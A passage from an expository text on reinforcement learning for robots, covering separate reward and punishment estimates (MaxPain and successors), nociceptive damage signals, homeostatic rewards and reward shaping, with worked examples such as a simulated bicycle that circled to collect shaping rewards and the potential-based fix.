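Animals offer one reason to doubt that a single scale is enough. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) say that some evidence suggests the brain has a separate system for punishment, and that this may partly be because biological systems have trouble representing negative quantities. A neuron, for example, can't fire fewer than zero times a second. A computer can easily store negative numbers, so the brain's solution may not suit a robot. Elfwing and Seymour therefore looked for a computational reason to keep reward and punishment separate, and found one in the way Q-learning predicts future reward.

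Because Q-learning updates each estimate from the highest one in the next state, its estimates are best-case predictions. Elfwing and Seymour argue that such predictions don't always lead to the safest behaviour. Their algorithm, MaxPain, keeps two sets of estimates:

- The reward estimates learn only from positive signals, in the usual way.
- The punishment estimates learn only from negative signals, and each update uses the lowest estimate in the next state. They predict how much punishment the robot would receive if it made the worst choice at every later step.

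When it acts, the robot combines the two, favouring actions with high reward estimates and avoiding those with the worst punishment estimates.

The five-cell strip shows the difference. Suppose a robot has finished learning from the −1 at the ledge and ignores the charger's reward, although reaching the charger still ends the episode. Its punishment estimates depend on which kind of update it used:

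| Cell | Best-case, moving left | Best-case, moving right | Worst-case, moving left | Worst-case, moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.729 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |

With best-case updates, the only warning is in cell 2. Moving left from cell 3 looks harmless because the robot could still turn round before the ledge. With worst-case updates, every cell next to a dangerous one takes on 0.9 of its danger, so the warning spreads along the whole strip and the robot already has a reason to move right in cell 3.

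In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) found the same pattern in a U-shaped maze on a 9 × 9 grid, where each collision with a wall brought −0.1. Worst-case updates gave positions along the walls a value of −1, the discounted total for a robot that drove into a wall forever (−0.1/(1 − 0.9)). Positions one step further away had a value of −0.9, and the safest positions had a value of −0.81. Best-case updates gave every position a value of 0.

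The extra warning is most useful while the robot still makes mistakes. A robot that sometimes moves at random is in more danger in cell 2 than in cell 3, but a best-case prediction leaves out that danger. Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain on a grid world and on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report that MaxPain substantially improved early exploration and learning and made behaviour much safer.

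But a worst-case prediction is a poor forecast of what the robot will do. In cell 4 the robot is one step from the charger, and its estimate for moving left is still −0.81. Avoiding punishment also doesn't give the robot a destination. When Wang and Uchibe trained a robot in the U-shaped maze on collisions alone, the version with worst-case updates soon reached the goal in early episodes, then found two safe positions and stayed there for long periods. This was a single run, but it resembles what happened to Evans's foraging robot, which stopped approaching poison and went back to wandering. A robot that stays away from a place also gathers no evidence that the place has become safe, which affects how long one bad experience influences its behavior.

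Other cautious methods assume the worst about the environment instead of about the robot's own choices. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues consider every way the environment could behave that fits the data collected so far, and choose the actions whose worst possible return is highest. Their method guards against what the robot doesn't know, whereas MaxPain's punishment estimates would warn about the ledge even if the robot knew the strip perfectly.

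### Softer predictions

Wang and Elfwing later worked with Uchibe on Deep MaxPain, which uses neural networks instead of tables. In 2024 Wang and Uchibe made a softer version, softDMP, that can use predictions between the best case and the worst. A setting called η (eta) controls the mixture. For n actions with estimates Q, the prediction is

(1/η) × log of the average of exp(ηQ) over the n actions

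The prediction equals the highest estimate when η is very large and positive, the plain average when η is 0, and the lowest estimate when η is very large and negative. If a state has two actions with estimates of 0 and −1, the prediction falls from 0 at very large positive η to −0.38 when η is 1, −0.5 when η is 0, −0.62 when η is −1, and −1 at very large negative η.

Wang and Uchibe tried 15 settings on a chain of 21 positions with a penalty of −0.1 at each end. The closer the setting was to the worst case, the more steeply the predicted danger rose towards the ends. Settings just above 0 also spread some warning inwards from the ends. So the spread of warnings comes from the kind of prediction the robot makes, and even a robot with only one set of estimates can produce some of it.

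The main test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range sensor, in a U-shaped maze, a T-shaped maze and a maze of three rooms. The robot received +5 for reaching a red cylinder and −0.5 for hitting a wall. The discount factor was 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment, so the worst possible punishment estimate was −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, the same size as the reward for the goal. At each moment, the robot compared its predictions of reward and punishment and used the larger one to choose its action.

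A robot that avoids walls soon has few collisions to learn from, so Wang and Uchibe gave theirs two memories. They stored each experience in one of the two at random, with odds that depended on how likely a pain-seeking policy was to choose that action compared with a goal-seeking policy. The robot then learned its punishment estimates from the memory that held more of the pain-seeking choices.

The study compared softDMP with three other learners, averaging five trials per method in each maze. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, soft Q-learning adds the adjustable prediction to a single set of estimates, and Deep MaxPain uses only best and worst cases. SoftDMP and soft Q-learning generally had shorter paths and fewer collisions than DQN and Deep MaxPain. Separate memories helped in most cases, but in the three-room maze the robot with a single memory hit the walls less often.

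Soft Q-learning was surprisingly good at avoiding collisions in the T-shaped and three-room mazes when its prediction was a plain average, although it had only one scale for reward and punishment. This result counts most against the claim that punishment needs its own system, because part of the benefit came from dropping the best-case assumption. Wang and Uchibe showed each soft method at its best setting of η for each maze, and they note that the rankings were sensitive to such settings.

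### Letting the two systems influence each other

In softDMP, reward and punishment come together only when the robot chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they should also affect each other during learning, as reward and punishment pathways seem to do in the brain. In their new version, klDMP, each system supplies a default policy for the other. The goal-seeking policy gives each action a probability in proportion to

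default probability × exp(η × reward estimate)

The default comes from the pain-avoiding policy. Suppose the robot can squeeze past a wall, with a reward estimate of 0.9, or take a detour, with an estimate of 0.8. The default gives squeezing past a probability of 0.1 and the detour 0.9. When η is 10, the robot takes the detour about 77 per cent of the time. When η is 100, the difference in estimated reward outweighs the default, and the robot squeezes past almost every time.

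Early in training, these defaults rest on poor estimates and can become overconfident. A default close to zero can block an action before the robot has learned much about it. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each default with a uniform one that treats every action alike. In a grid maze with +1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision, the unmixed version took shortcuts close to the walls and its punishment estimates spread poorly. Making the default 30 per cent uniform produced safer routes.

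Wang and Uchibe then returned to the three TurtleBot3 mazes, with the same rewards of +5 and −0.5 and five runs per method. DQN had the longest paths and the most collisions, especially in the three-room maze. Soft Q-learning was safer but still took long routes. SoftDMP reduced collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied widely in the three-room maze. KlDMP learned slightly more slowly at the start but ended with competitive path lengths and a steadier collision rate than softDMP. They present these results as graphs, without a table of figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

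It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the coupling. The best results in these mazes came with η at 1,000 and defaults that were 60 per cent uniform. If the robot has five actions, as it did in 2024, every default probability then lies between 0.12 and 0.52. The default has very little influence at that η, because it can reverse a choice only when two reward estimates differ by less than about 0.0015, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 5. KlDMP also had extra network outputs for its policies that the other methods lacked.

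The comparison with softDMP may not have been entirely fair either. The 2026 tests used an η of 10,000, described as its best earlier setting. In the 2024 paper, however, the best settings for softDMP with separate memories were 1,000 for the U-shaped maze and the three rooms, and 100 for the T-shaped maze.

### Limits instead of penalties

Designers can also limit a robot's collisions directly. In constrained learning, the robot receives a reward and a separate cost, and it looks for the highest return while keeping the cost within a limit, such as one collision in a hundred trips. The designers don't have to decide how many cans a collision is worth. *To the Max* (2024) describes how some researchers train estimates of the highest single future cost, then look for the best-performing policy that stays within the limit.

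This would fix one of the failures on the five-cell strip. If falling has a cost of 1 and the limit is below 1, the limit rules out any policy that leads over the ledge, however large the penalty per step. From cell 2, the best remaining policy is to go to the charger, which gives −1.09. The limit would not help with the robot that gets a reward of 0.2 per step and never charges, because moving about forever stays within the limit.

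According to Wang and Uchibe, constrained methods try to prevent failures, whereas MaxPain and its successors learn from them. Constrained methods often come with guarantees under stated assumptions. MaxPain and its successors need collisions to learn where the danger is, which is a serious drawback for a robot that can't survive its first fall. Constrained learning doesn't completely remove this problem, since a robot that starts with no information about a ledge still has to discover it somehow.

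The 2024 and 2026 experiments in the TurtleBot3 mazes did not include a constrained learner, so they can't show whether separate punishment estimates are safer than an explicit limit. Constrained learning also separates harm from reward, so its success would count more against MaxPain's worst-case predictions than against the idea of separating the two.

Simulated mazes are useful for studying how warnings spread, because researchers can calculate the correct value of every position in a small grid, and a simulated robot can hit the walls thousands of times without damage. The mazes are less informative about safety. Every collision brings the same −0.5, whether it would have scratched the paint or broken a wheel, and the robot drives on with its sensors intact. A collision may change the body that a physical robot has learned to control, and the robot needs a way to detect the damage before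 it can learn from it.

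## Pain-like signals from the robot's own body

Engineers can detect damage by fitting a robot with sensors that measure how hard something presses on it or how close a joint is to the end of its range. A reading that indicates actual or threatened damage is a *nociceptive signal*, named after nociceptors, the receptors in animals that respond to harmful stimuli.

Nociception differs from punishment, which need not involve damage. When the tutor touched the iCub's left hand after a wrong answer, the touch punished the robot without damaging its body. An arm that jerks back from a hard knock has a nociceptive signal, but that signal is a punishment only if a learning rule uses it.

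The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant "sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) use the term "nociception" for robots because pain is subjective. The same harmful stimulus can hurt a person more or less depending on anxiety and expectation, and people with chronic pain can suffer without any physical cause.

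### Withdrawal reflexes

Most robots with nociceptive signals use them to trigger a movement that engineers programmed in advance. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, built a graded version for a KUKA robot arm with a touch sensor at its tip. Their software models a skin two centimetres thick, with three layers of artificial neurons. The deeper an object presses in, the more neurons fire. Some neurons respond to the speed or stress of the contact, and others to repeated contacts. The controller sorts the combined signal into four classes:

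| Class | Kind of contact | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| None | No contact, or a soft one | Holds its position and compensates for any push |
| Light | May harm the arm or interrupt its task | Retracts smoothly, then returns when the contact ends |
| Moderate | A strong collision | Retracts faster and further, and may then return |
| Severe | May have damaged the arm | Stops trying to hold a position, supports its own weight and damps its motion |

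The last response keeps the arm from pushing against whatever hit it and making the damage worse. Kuehn told Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, that pain protects people by making them move away from its source. He and Haddadin also expect the reflex to protect human workers, since undetected damage to a robot can cause accidents.

A reflex of this kind leaves the policy unchanged. After a light knock, the arm returns to the place where the object hit it, however many times it has been hit before. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe an earlier reflex by Matsunaga and colleagues. After a collision, the robot moved away and avoided that location until a simulated pain signal had faded, but it kept no lasting record of the obstacle.

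Engineers have also programmed reflexes that act before damage occurs. Shimizu and colleagues gave the iCub a set of movements that protect its head and torso in a fall, but optimised these movements for falls from a motionless upright position. Ruiz-del-Solar and colleagues made a system for football robots that can handle a fall from any position, provided the ground is even. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could improve on such preprogrammed reactions.

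More recent work puts the reflex in the skin itself. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin that detects harmful pressure and triggers a protective movement without central processing. The team published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025. (New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* credits the Technical University of Munich, but the Hong Kong university lists the paper among its own publications.)

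Each sensor in this skin produces electrical pulses that become more frequent as pressure rises. According to BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?*, a circuit called the pain centre fires when pressure passes a threshold, or when it stays moderately high for long enough. The robot can then pull the limb away. The skin uses about 2.5 milliwatts when nothing touches it and 5.6 milliwatts under heavy contact, while current electronic skins use about 118 milliwatts continuously. A doctoral thesis from the same university, *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, gives the skin's pressure resolution as 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a one-gram object. The skin can also detect where it is torn, and its sections detach for replacement.

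A reflex can involve some learning if the robot associates a harmless signal with a harmful one. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes a robot arm whose circuits link touch with nociception, so that touch can come to trigger the escape movement. The arm learns when to withdraw, but the movement itself is preprogrammed.

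### The damage signal as an input

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a nociceptive signal would help a robot learn a new skill, and whether it works better as a punishment or as extra information. They simulated a simplified arm of the small humanoid NAO, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. When a joint entered the top or bottom tenth of its range, it triggered a nociceptive signal, which was strongest at the mechanical limit.

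The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | Inputs to the network | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Target position and joint angles | 10 for reaching the target |
| Reward and punishment | The same | 10 for reaching the target, and as low as −0.1 per step near the joint limits |
| Reward and nociception | The same, plus one nociceptive input per joint | 10 for reaching the target |
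| All three | The same, plus one nociceptive input per joint | 10 for reaching the target, and as low as −0.1 per step near the joint limits |

Each joint has its own nociceptive input, which is positive near the upper limit and negative near the lower one, so the learner can tell which joint is in danger and in which direction. When the same signal is used as punishment, it is averaged over the two joints, stripped of direction and added to the reward as a single number.

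The learner had an actor and a critic, as in the 1983 pole-balancer, but both were neural networks. In each round of training, or epoch, the arm practised 1,000 pairs of starting position and target. For each condition, an automated search ran for 50 generations, testing 32 combinations of settings at a time to find those that left the hand closest to its targets. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues then took the best four combinations for each condition, trained each from ten random starting points for 20 epochs, and tested the arms on 1,000 new pairs of position and target.

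The results below are relative to the arm that learned from reward only. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect.

| Measure | With punishment | With nociceptive input | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | 44% worse (below 0.0001) | 1% better (1.00) | 19% worse (0.03) |
| Nociceptive signal during learning | 50% higher (below 0.0001) | 3% lower (0.90) | 27% higher (below 0.0001) |
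| Nociceptive signal after learning | 23% higher (0.44) | 22% lower (0.49) | 18% higher (0.64) |
| Distance from target after learning | 7% lower (0.96) | 31% lower (0.15) | 9% lower (0.93) |
| Steps per reach after learning | 3% more (0.20) | 3% fewer (0.11) | 1% more (0.98) |

The punishment was meant to keep the arm's joints away from their limits, but during learning it drove them closer, raising the nociceptive signal by half. It also slowed learning. The evidence for both effects is strong. Giving the arm nociceptive input along with the punishment partly offset the harm.

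The evidence that nociceptive input helps by itself is weaker. The 31 per cent reduction in error could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and the only clear advantage over reward alone was 1.5 per cent fewer steps during learning. But nociceptive input did clearly better than punishment. After training, the arm with the extra inputs had a nociceptive signal 36 per cent lower than the punished arm's (p = 0.02). If engineers already have a sensor for joint limits, this result favours giving its signal to the policy as an input over subtracting it from the reward.

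Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that punishment did harm because it is combined with reward into a single number. A reward of 100 with a punishment of −90 gives the learner 10, the same as a reward of 10 with no punishment. Such overlap can't have happened often here, because the search had selected a reward of 10 and the mildest punishment available. A successful reach therefore always gave between 9.9 and 10, and an unsuccessful step never gave more than 0.

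The learning rule may matter more. In the pole-balancer, a negative error makes the actor less likely to repeat an action, but this arm's actor changed only when the error was positive, because moving away from a bad action doesn't guarantee a better one. A punishment could therefore lower the critic's estimates, but it couldn't directly discourage the movement that caused it. An actor that also learned from negative errors might respond differently.

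Other experiments did find a benefit from punishment. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues cite a reaching task in which an arm learned faster when Tamosiunaite and colleagues (2009) punished it for hitting its joint limits. That arm also received a reward whenever it moved closer to the target. The NAO arm received a reward only when it reached the target, so punishment was its only feedback before its first success, and it may have learned about its joint limits before it learned to reach. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a maze study by Balkenius and Winberg (2008), in which a separate module for punishment, similar to MaxPain's separate estimates, reduced the number of steps needed to learn a route.

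### Keeping the body near a set point

The body's needs can also define the reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that a primary reward is an outcome that meets a physiological need. *Homeostasis* means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature, within a narrow range. The theory is about animals, but it applies equally well to a robot that has to manage its battery and motor heat.

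The theory treats each regulated quantity as one dimension of a space, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains. The body's present condition is a point in that space, and so is its ideal condition, the *set point*. The distance between the two is the *drive*, D. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The same event can be a reward or a punishment, depending on the state of the robot's body. Suppose a robot's battery is 0.3 below its set point and its motor temperature is 0.4 above, on scales that make the two comparable. If the drive D is the straight-line distance from the set points, it equals √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Charging the battery to its set point lowers D to 0.4, which gives a reward of 0.1. If the motors were already at the right temperature, the same charge would lower D from 0.3 to 0 and give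 a reward of 0.3. If the battery is already at its set point, charging it further raises D and gives a negative reward.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The reason becomes visible when the rewards are added up. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each later step, the return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

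The robot cannot change D₀, so it can raise the return only by keeping the later drives small. This depends on discounting. Suppose the robot lets its motors overheat, which raises the drive by 0.2, and then cools them on the next step. With γ at 1, the rewards of −0.2 and 0.2 cancel. With γ at 0.9, the total is −0.2 + 0.18 = −0.02, so overheating lowers the return even if the robot recovers.

Designers still have to choose the set points and decide how many degrees of heat are as bad as a given loss of charge. These choices are part of the robot's built-in value system, which designers fix before learning starts. A nociceptive signal fits this scheme if one of the regulated quantities is the condition of the robot's body, with "undamaged" as the set point. Unlike charge or temperature, that quantity may never return to its set point. Gear wear is permanent, so a robot that has to wear out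 several gears to learn which tasks damage them learns too late to prevent that damage.

### Remembering which work does damage

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, preprint, September 2026) examines an agent that has only one body and can't learn how fast it wears without causing wear. The agent's decision rules are fixed before its life begins, and it makes no Q-learning updates or changes to a network. During its life, it mainly updates a record of how much reward each kind of work brings and how strong a nociceptive signal it produces.

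The main simulation follows a floor layer's knee from age 16 to 65. Each year the agent divides its time among eight kinds of working day, and the best-paid kind is hard on the knee. Wear accumulates according to

integrity next year = integrity now − (wear caused by the work ÷ wear resistance)

Wear resistance varies between bodies, and the agent never observes it. Worn cartilage prevents the deep bend that kneeling requires. The career ends when no available mix of work produces at least half of a healthy body's output.

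The nociceptive signal for each kind of work is its load on the knee multiplied by a sensitivity that rises with wear. The agent chooses the best-paid mix of work whose total expected signal stays below a ceiling of 0.38. It assumes that work it hasn't tried, or has forgotten, will produce no signal.

That assumption explains why memory matters. The signal from harmful work stops when the work stops. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the agent does one kind of work per year. Heavy work pays best and gives a signal of 0.6, medium work pays less and gives 0.5, and light work pays least and gives 0.2:

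| Year | Remembers only last year | Remembers every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy | Heavy |
| 2 | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Heavy | Light |
| 4 | Medium | Light |

In the second year, both agents know that heavy work exceeds the ceiling, so they switch to the best-paid work that still looks harmless. By the third year, the forgetful agent has a record only of medium work, so heavy work looks harmless again and the agent returns to it. It will alternate between the two forever and never try light work. An agent that forgot even last year's signal would do heavy work every year, because it would expect no signal from any work. In Maass's simulation, the signal added nothing to such an agent's career.

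Maass ran 2,000 simulated bodies under several rules:

| Rule | Age when the career ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, remembering only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal, with lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Pessimistic estimates for untried work | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Sparing the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal and lasting memory together add 4.4 years. Without lasting memory, the gain is about one year, or as little as half a year, depending on how the program breaks ties. The agent without lasting memory went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while the one with it never did. With lasting memory, 69 per cent of bodies had longer careers and none had shorter ones, although 23 per cent produced less over their lives.

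The two cautious rules at the bottom of the table gave even longer careers but less output. Maass doesn't accept them as fair comparisons because they rely on knowing which work is gentlest. A newcomer to the trade wouldn't know this, though a robot's designers often would. When Maass trained agents across a population of bodies, so that they could learn a cautious schedule in advance, adding the signal and memory lengthened their careers by only 0.65 years and slightly reduced their output. Under a work rule limiting how much any body could kneel, the signal and memory shortened the average career by about a year.

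Maass also simulated a care robot that lifts patients until its safety certification lapses. Without the signal, it served 51.5 months. With the signal and no lasting memory, it served 323.3 months, but adding lasting memory reduced that by 34 months. This robot can work out the cost of every activity from its motor readings, including activities it isn't doing, so it doesn't need to remember them. Lasting memory is therefore useful when a robot's sensors can detect harm only while the robot is causing it.

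In a third simulation, each machine in a fleet had one kind of work that it couldn't tolerate, and the third incident destroyed it. Trained agents with both the signal and memory lost 15 per cent of their machines, compared with 55 per cent for those without the signal and 53 per cent for those without memory. Maass had predicted this ordering before building the simulation. He had also predicted a median loss below 15 per cent, but at the default training setting the median was 38 per cent.

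All these results come from simulations by one author. Maass took the rate of cartilage loss from published studies of people, but those people were already sparing their joints, which probably makes the simulated benefit too small. He chose the spread of wear resistance between bodies himself, and the gain varied from 3.1 to 5.6 years across the range he tried. The argument about forgetting is better supported than these figures because it follows from the decision rule and doesn't depend on how fast a knee wears.

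### Whether the signals are felt

The people who build these systems claim less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuehn and Haddadin write about teaching robots "how to feel pain", but they distinguish nociceptive signals from the emotional experience of pain and say their work concerns the signals. New Atlas reports that the researchers who developed the Hong Kong skin say it detects only mechanical stress. Maass states that "nothing affective is implemented" in his agents.

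Reinforcement learners might still matter morally because they resemble animals. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues note that the temporal-difference error resembles the activity of dopamine neurons, and both animals and robots learn to avoid what has harmed them. If such similarities are evidence of feeling in an animal, they might be weak evidence of it in a machine. The reply is that a signed number is evidence only of what the signal does. A minus sign alone can't show that anything hurts, since the can-collecting robot's best policy stayed the same when all its punishments were removed. Someone defending the comparison with animals could point instead to the temporal-difference error, which stays the same if the designers also adjust the starting estimates. But the error is also defined by its effect on learning, and observing that effect doesn't settle whether the robot feels anything.

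## Rewards written by designers

A battery gauge or a damage sensor can supply part of a reward, but nothing in a robot's body detects whether a shirt is folded or a cable is in the right socket, so designers have to write the reward function for such tasks. The simplest kind is a *sparse reward*, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. As long as the designers can detect success reliably, the robot can get the reward only by doing what they wanted.

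But a sparse reward gives the robot nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Suppose the five-cell strip is longer and has a wall at the left end in place of the ledge. The robot starts against the wall and moves at random, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. Every value estimate stays at 0 until the robot reaches the charger, which takes 420 moves on average if the charger is 20 cells away and 10,100 if it is 100 cells away.

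Tasks with several stages have a related problem. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, point out that a robot's chance of completing the whole task is roughly the product of its chances of completing each stage. If those chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the robot finishes the task in about 9 of 100 attempts. It gets a reward of 0 for the other 91, including about 36 in which it failed only the last stage.

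Designers add shaping rewards for intermediate steps, or divide the task into parts and reward each part separately. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, in which a trainer first rewards rough approximations of a behaviour and then gradually requires closer ones.

### Early robots with intermediate rewards

Mahadevan and Connell, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, blamed slow learning on infrequent rewards. Their robot at IBM, OBELIX, had to find cardboard boxes and push them across a room. They divided this task among three modules, each with its own reward function and its own Q-learning:

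| Module | Reward | Punishment | When it controls the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a box | +3 for moving forward with something close in front | −1 if nothing is close in front | When neither of the other modules applies |
| Pushing | +1 for moving forward in contact with the box | −3 for losing contact | While pushing, and for five steps after losing the box |
| Getting unstuck | +1 for moving forward again | −3 for staying stuck | Whenever the robot is stuck, and for five steps afterwards |

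If two modules applied at once, getting unstuck took priority over pushing, and pushing over finding. The five extra steps gave the pushing module a chance to recover a box that had slipped to one side. Without them, the module would have lost control of the robot as soon as it made a mistake.

OBELIX had eight sonar sensors, an infrared sensor for contact and a check on its motor current. Together they produced 18 yes-or-no readings, which give about a quarter of a million possible states. A training run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit less than one per cent of them. Mahadevan and Connell therefore had the robot apply what it learned in one state to similar states. One version treated states as similar if few of their important readings differed, and the other sorted states into statistical clusters.

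A single learner that received 1 for pushing a box and 0 otherwise pushed boxes less often than the robot with three modules. With clusters, the single learner pushed a box in 35 of the 2,000 steps and the modular robot in 72. With the other method, the figures were 27 and 65. Even the modular robot with clusters spent less than four per cent of its time pushing, partly because sonar is bad at detecting boxes.

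The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more frequent rewards. The designers also told the modular robot, but not the single learner, when to use each skill and which skill took priority. And some of the skills hardly needed learning. A robot that moved at random was good at getting unstuck, since its movements soon freed it from an obstacle.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list other robots from the same period that learned from intermediate rewards. In 1992, Gullapalli and Barto trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard. In 1994, Dorigo and Colombetti used shaping to teach a robot a behaviour modelled on an animal's, with a trainer using rewards to make suggestions while the robot practised.

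Also in 1994, Mataric trained four mobile robots to forage. The robots started with ready-made behaviours and learned which one to use in each situation. Mataric rewarded several different events instead of one final success, and added *progress estimators*, functions that measure whether a robot is getting closer to a particular goal while still pursuing it. A robot carrying an object home, for example, could receive a reward for getting closer to home. The estimators made learning less sensitive to occasional errors and discouraged the robots from switching rapidly between behaviours. They also made it less likely that a lucky success would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

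### A bicycle that went round in circles

Rewarding progress can give a learner a new way to score. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. They used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate from the action the learner actually takes next. Balancing and steering at the same time was difficult, so they taught the learner to balance first.

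To help a bicycle find a goal, its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles because it collected the reward on every lap, whenever it headed towards the goal.

The same thing can happen on the original five-cell strip, with its ledge and charger. Suppose designers add 0.3 for each step towards the charger and nothing for a step away from it. From cell 3, with a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the charger now has a return of

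0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 1) = 1.47

The robot could instead move back and forth between cells 3 and 4. It would then get 0.3 on every second step, which adds up to

0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.9⁴ × 0.3 + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.81) = 1.58

The best policy is therefore to go back and forth forever and never charge. Even in cell 4, beside the charger, stepping back to continue the loop is worth 1.42, while charging is worth 1.3.

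A smaller bonus would avoid the problem. The loop is better only if the bonus is above about 0.27, so with a bonus of 0.25 the robot would go to the charger. But this threshold depends on how much weight the robot gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, it falls to about 0.02.

Another repair is to subtract 0.3 for each step away from the charger. A robot that moves back and forth would then gain 0.3 for each step right and lose 0.3 for each step back, for a discounted total of 0.16. The total is slightly above zero because each gain comes one step before the matching loss, which is therefore discounted more. Reaching the charger is still worth 1.47, so the robot goes there.

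### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to remove that remainder as well. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back. Multiplying the new potential by the discount factor makes the gains and losses cancel exactly over time. If the robot visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted total of extra rewards is

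[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The potentials of s₂, s₃ and every later state cancel in the same way, which leaves only the two ends of the sum. After n steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at step n, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, and the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, the term disappears because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from that state, so the best policy stays the same.

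On the five-cell strip, a designer could give cells 2, 3 and 4 potentials of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, with 0 at the ledge and the charger. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 then brings 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27. Moving back brings 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, which is worth −0.27 after one step of discounting. The loop gives the robot nothing. The returns from cell 3 are:

| Reward function | Going to the charger | Moving between cells 3 and 4 forever | Going over the ledge |
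|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| With 0.3 for each step towards the charger | 1.47 | 1.58 | −0.9 |
| With potential-based shaping | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The returns equal the original ones because cell 3 has a potential of 0. Starting from cell 4, every return would be 0.3 lower than the original, so the best choice would stay the same.

The extra reward still helps the robot early on. The first step from cell 3 to cell 4, which changed no estimate in the original task, now has a temporal-difference error of 0.27. At a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for moving right from cell 3 rises to 0.135 before the robot has ever reached the charger.

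A designer could get the same effect as potential-based shaping without any extra reward by starting each estimate at the potential of its state, which gives the robot better first guesses. Suppose one Q-learner starts its estimates at 0 and receives F, and another starts them at Φ(s) and learns without F. If both have the same experiences, their temporal-difference errors are identical at every step, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s).

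It also explains the lump sum needed earlier, when designers added a constant c to every reward in a task that could end. A potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every cell adds c to the reward on each ordinary step. On the last step, where the new potential is 0, it adds c/(1 − γ), which is the lump sum. Leaving out the lump sum is equivalent to giving the end of the episode a nonzero potential, so the best policy could change.

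### Conditions and limits of the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive shaping reward without this form can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* add that this half of the theorem assumes that actions could lead anywhere. In a particular task, other bonuses may therefore leave the best policy unchanged, as a bonus of 0.25 does in the five-cell strip when the discount factor is 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task.

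In the basic theorem, the potential depends only on the state and stays the same throughout training. F must also use the same discount factor as the robot's return. Designers need a different proof if they want to reward a particular action, such as braking, or keep adjusting the potentials as the robot learns. They also need one if several robots learn together, because the 1999 guarantee covers a single learner, as Lu and colleagues note. It would not cover Mataric's four foraging robots even if their progress estimators had the right form.

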